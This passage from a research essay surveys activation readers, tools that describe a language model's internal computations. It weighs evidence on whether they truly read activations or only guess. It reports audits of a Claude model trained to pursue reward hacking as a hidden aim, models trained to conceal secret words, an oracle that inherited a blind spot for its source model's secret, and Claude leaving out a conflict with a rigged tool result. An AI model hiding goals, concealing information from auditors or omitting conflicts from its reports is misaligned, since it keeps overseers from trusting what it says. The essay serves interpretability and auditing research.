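The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from a problem and some sample descriptions, without reading any activations. A single invented description was usually worse than the real one, but the best of ten had a reconstruction loss as low as the real one's. The researchers needed the real activation to pick the best, but choosing among ten provides at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information. Judged by reconstruction loss, the real descriptions therefore contained little that Claude could not guess from the problem.

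These results don't rule out real reading of the activations. The activations came from about two thirds of the way through the network, where the target may not yet have computed an answer, in which case even a perfect reader would have had little to report. A simple probe at that layer predicted the first token of Gemma's answer no better than always guessing 1.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

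If a low loss required true descriptions, an autoencoder that started from false ones would have to correct them. Another group tested this in 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B. They trained one autoencoder normally and started another from false descriptions. To get these, they told Claude to write statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. For example, Claude wrote that a Latin American textile craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

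| | Started from Claude's best guesses | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the second autoencoder was almost as good at reconstruction as the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning they did not fit the text. Training also made the normal autoencoder's claims less plausible.

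The loss requires only that different activations lead to different descriptions that the reconstructor can learn to tell apart. If the verbalizer always describes recipes as football reports and greyhounds as cats, the reconstructor can learn to translate back. This is the same kind of private code as the program that adds 10 to every number it writes. The descriptions also kept some true information, since even Claude's false statements usually quoted the end of the passage correctly. An autoencoder that started from descriptions of only the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few accurate words may account for most of the reconstruction.

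Training does remove text that carries no information. The same researchers added a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage to each of Claude's guesses, and it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation and took up space in a description of limited length. A false statement that varies with the text is useful to the reconstructor, so training puts no pressure on the model to remove it.

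This was one small model with little training data, and larger autoencoders are more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text supported claims about its general theme more often than claims about its details (64% versus 24% for Claude Opus 4.6). Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. Rewording or translating the descriptions barely affected reconstruction, so these autoencoders did not seem to rely on a code hidden in the exact wording. But false statements could still work as a code through their meaning, which translation preserves.

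The details matter most in a trace, because a specific claim like "100 ÷ 24 is a little over 4" would show how the target got its answer, while a theme like "a division problem about money" would not.

### Where readers show real signal

Some of the poor results for oracles come from how researchers scored them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the original Qwen oracle tended to answer "No" to every question. Its accuracy on the flattery task was 50%, the same as guessing, but it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the user had influenced the answer, with an AUC of 0.83. Scoring doesn't explain all of the poor results, since the earlier researchers had also measured an AUC, on only 20 traces, and found 0.60.

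Bauer and colleagues also showed that checking whether repeated answers agree can filter out many errors. In one task, the target was trained never to say its secret word, and the oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. The researchers then asked ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. The filter works when wrong guesses vary, so it would not catch an oracle that answers 10 or 12 to every arithmetic problem.

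They also improved the training by adding questions about what the target would write next in its own trace. A language model chose questions that were hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, the oracle's overall score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were less vague but still frequently invented details.

Anthropic's results come mainly from auditing, in which researchers look for the cause of unwanted behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

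In a case closer to hidden reasoning, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The reader's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which is an independent method, supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude read the question.

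Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had an automated agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Agents with an autoencoder could identify this hidden aim without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. However, the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it could have written about reward models using knowledge inherited from that model rather than information in a particular activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants a lead, but it weakens the result as evidence that readers report a model's reasoning at a given moment.

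An oracle copied from a model can also inherit a tendency not to report what that model was trained to hide. In another experiment, from 2026, researchers trained versions of Qwen3 8B to keep a secret word and then made an oracle from each. The oracle made from the model that was hiding "leaf" became bad at reporting "leaf", though it could still report other models' secret words. A probe could find the missing word in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but did not write it. It was usually confident in its wrong answer.

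### Separating reading from guessing

Several controls can help to show whether a report depends on the target's computation.

| Control | Result if the reader is only guessing |
|---|---|
| Withhold the activations, or swap in another problem's | The reader does about as well |
| Give a comparable model the text without the activations | That model does as well as the reader |
| Keep the problem the same and change the computation | The reader writes the same steps |
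| Choose problems that the target got wrong | The reader writes a correct solution anyway |
| Edit the description and steer the target with the change | An unrelated edit has as much effect |

Withholding the activations identifies a reader that answers from its own knowledge. Qwen oracles asked about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. But a reader that recovers the problem from the activations and solves it itself will also fail to answer without them. A reader that passes this test therefore uses the activations, but may not be reading any reasoning from them.

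*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a second model, the reader, can predict which of four candidate answers a CODI model built on GPT-2 will give to a GSM8K problem. The reader received the CODI model's latent vectors and the candidates, but not the problem. With the vectors set to zero, it was right 35.9% of the time. Chance is 25%, so the candidates alone helped to predict the answer. With the real vectors, a compact reader that scores the candidates was right 76.1% of the time, and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters was right 76.8% of the time.

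The additional 40 points must come from the vectors. The reader could in principle have gained them by recovering the problem from the vectors and solving it, but the target's mistakes make this unlikely. The target solved only about 42% of the test problems, and the researchers drew some of the wrong candidates from the correct solutions. A reader that recovered and correctly solved every problem would match the target's answer in little more than 42% of cases, apart from lucky guesses when the correct answer was not among the candidates. To reach 76%, the reader had to use information about the target's own answer.

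In a second task, the reader judged whether a given number appears in the standard solution. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% with the vectors set to zero to 76.2% with the real ones. The reader could do this task just by recovering the problem from the vectors, because the labels describe the standard solution and not what the target computed.

A text-only baseline is fair only if the comparison model has similar training. Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle given activations from 50 tokens explained changes of direction better than an ordinary Qwen model that had read the full text. In an early run, they trained a model on the same tasks with text in place of activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They consider that run too uncertain to be strong evidence, but it suggests that some of an oracle's advantage may come from practice at answering such questions.

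The third control comes closest to the criterion for confabulation. An experimenter could train one copy of the target to memorise the answers to a set of word problems and leave another copy to calculate them. Both copies would see the same text and give the same answers, so a reader that described a multiplication in both cases would fail. Bauer and colleagues ran a simpler version, using activations from identical tokens in different contexts, and their improved oracle did better than the original. Changing one number in the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with latent vectors, is easier but less informative here, since a reader that recovers the new problem will also change the steps it reports.

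Steering can test whether the target uses the information in the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment described earlier, in which Claude plans to end a line with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the target's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

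Adding the word "mouse" to a description might make the target more likely to write "mouse". In a better test, researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. Steering with the difference between the original and edited descriptions made Claude choose odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector, even though the edit did not name any number.

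Results on the competition maths problems were less convincing. Gemma had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561, the smallest Carmichael number (a kind of composite number that passes a common test for primes). The reader's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, and steering with a corrected version made Gemma answer 6. However, Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, so the description is weak evidence that the reader had found a hidden mistake. Over 65 such problems, steering with a corrected description fixed 11 answers and steering with a correction from another problem fixed 10, so almost any steering seems to have been enough to change these answers.

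### Training models to explain their own computations

Researchers can also build such checks into the training labels. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first ran experiments on a target, then trained other models to predict the results. They used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given direction in the network?
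- What happens to the answer if we replace an activation with one from another prompt, for example from a sentence about Rome instead of Paris?
- Would the answer change if we removed part of the prompt, such as a hint?

For the last two, the correct label depends on what the target did in the experiment. A model that always gives the most plausible explanation will score worse whenever the experiment contradicts it. If a hint changed the target's answer, the explainer has to predict that change, however good the target's stated reasons are. The explainer can still learn general patterns, such as the fact that hints usually matter, and it predicts single effects instead of a whole chain of steps.

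Belinda Li and colleagues also asked whether a model explains itself better than other models can, using Llama 3.1 8B as the model to be explained. This table shows scores out of 100 for the first kind of question. The scores in the second column come from a language model that compared each explanation with a reference description. The third column shows how well the explanations predicted where ordinary activations would be strong, although training had covered only isolated features.

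| Explainer | Features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target explained its own activations much better than Qwen or the far larger Llama 70B. Belinda Li and colleagues call this privileged access and found signs of it in all three tasks. But two models closely related to the target did almost as well. The 70B model also improved greatly after the researchers trained a conversion between its activations and the target's. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using a compatible internal format.

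*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same argument about this line of work. A model already operates in its own representational space, while another model has to learn to translate from it, so the difference between them does not show that the first model examines its own thinking.

A model's advantage in explaining itself can disappear when the explainer doesn't have to read activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how each of them would respond to altered prompts, using examples of the model's own behaviour and, separately, examples of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result in which models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output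 is) than that of other models.

A developer who wants an activation reader therefore has a practical reason to start from the target model or a close relative, because doing so requires less translation. That choice doesn't make the reports trustworthy, and it can introduce its own blind spot, as it did in the oracle that would not write "leaf".
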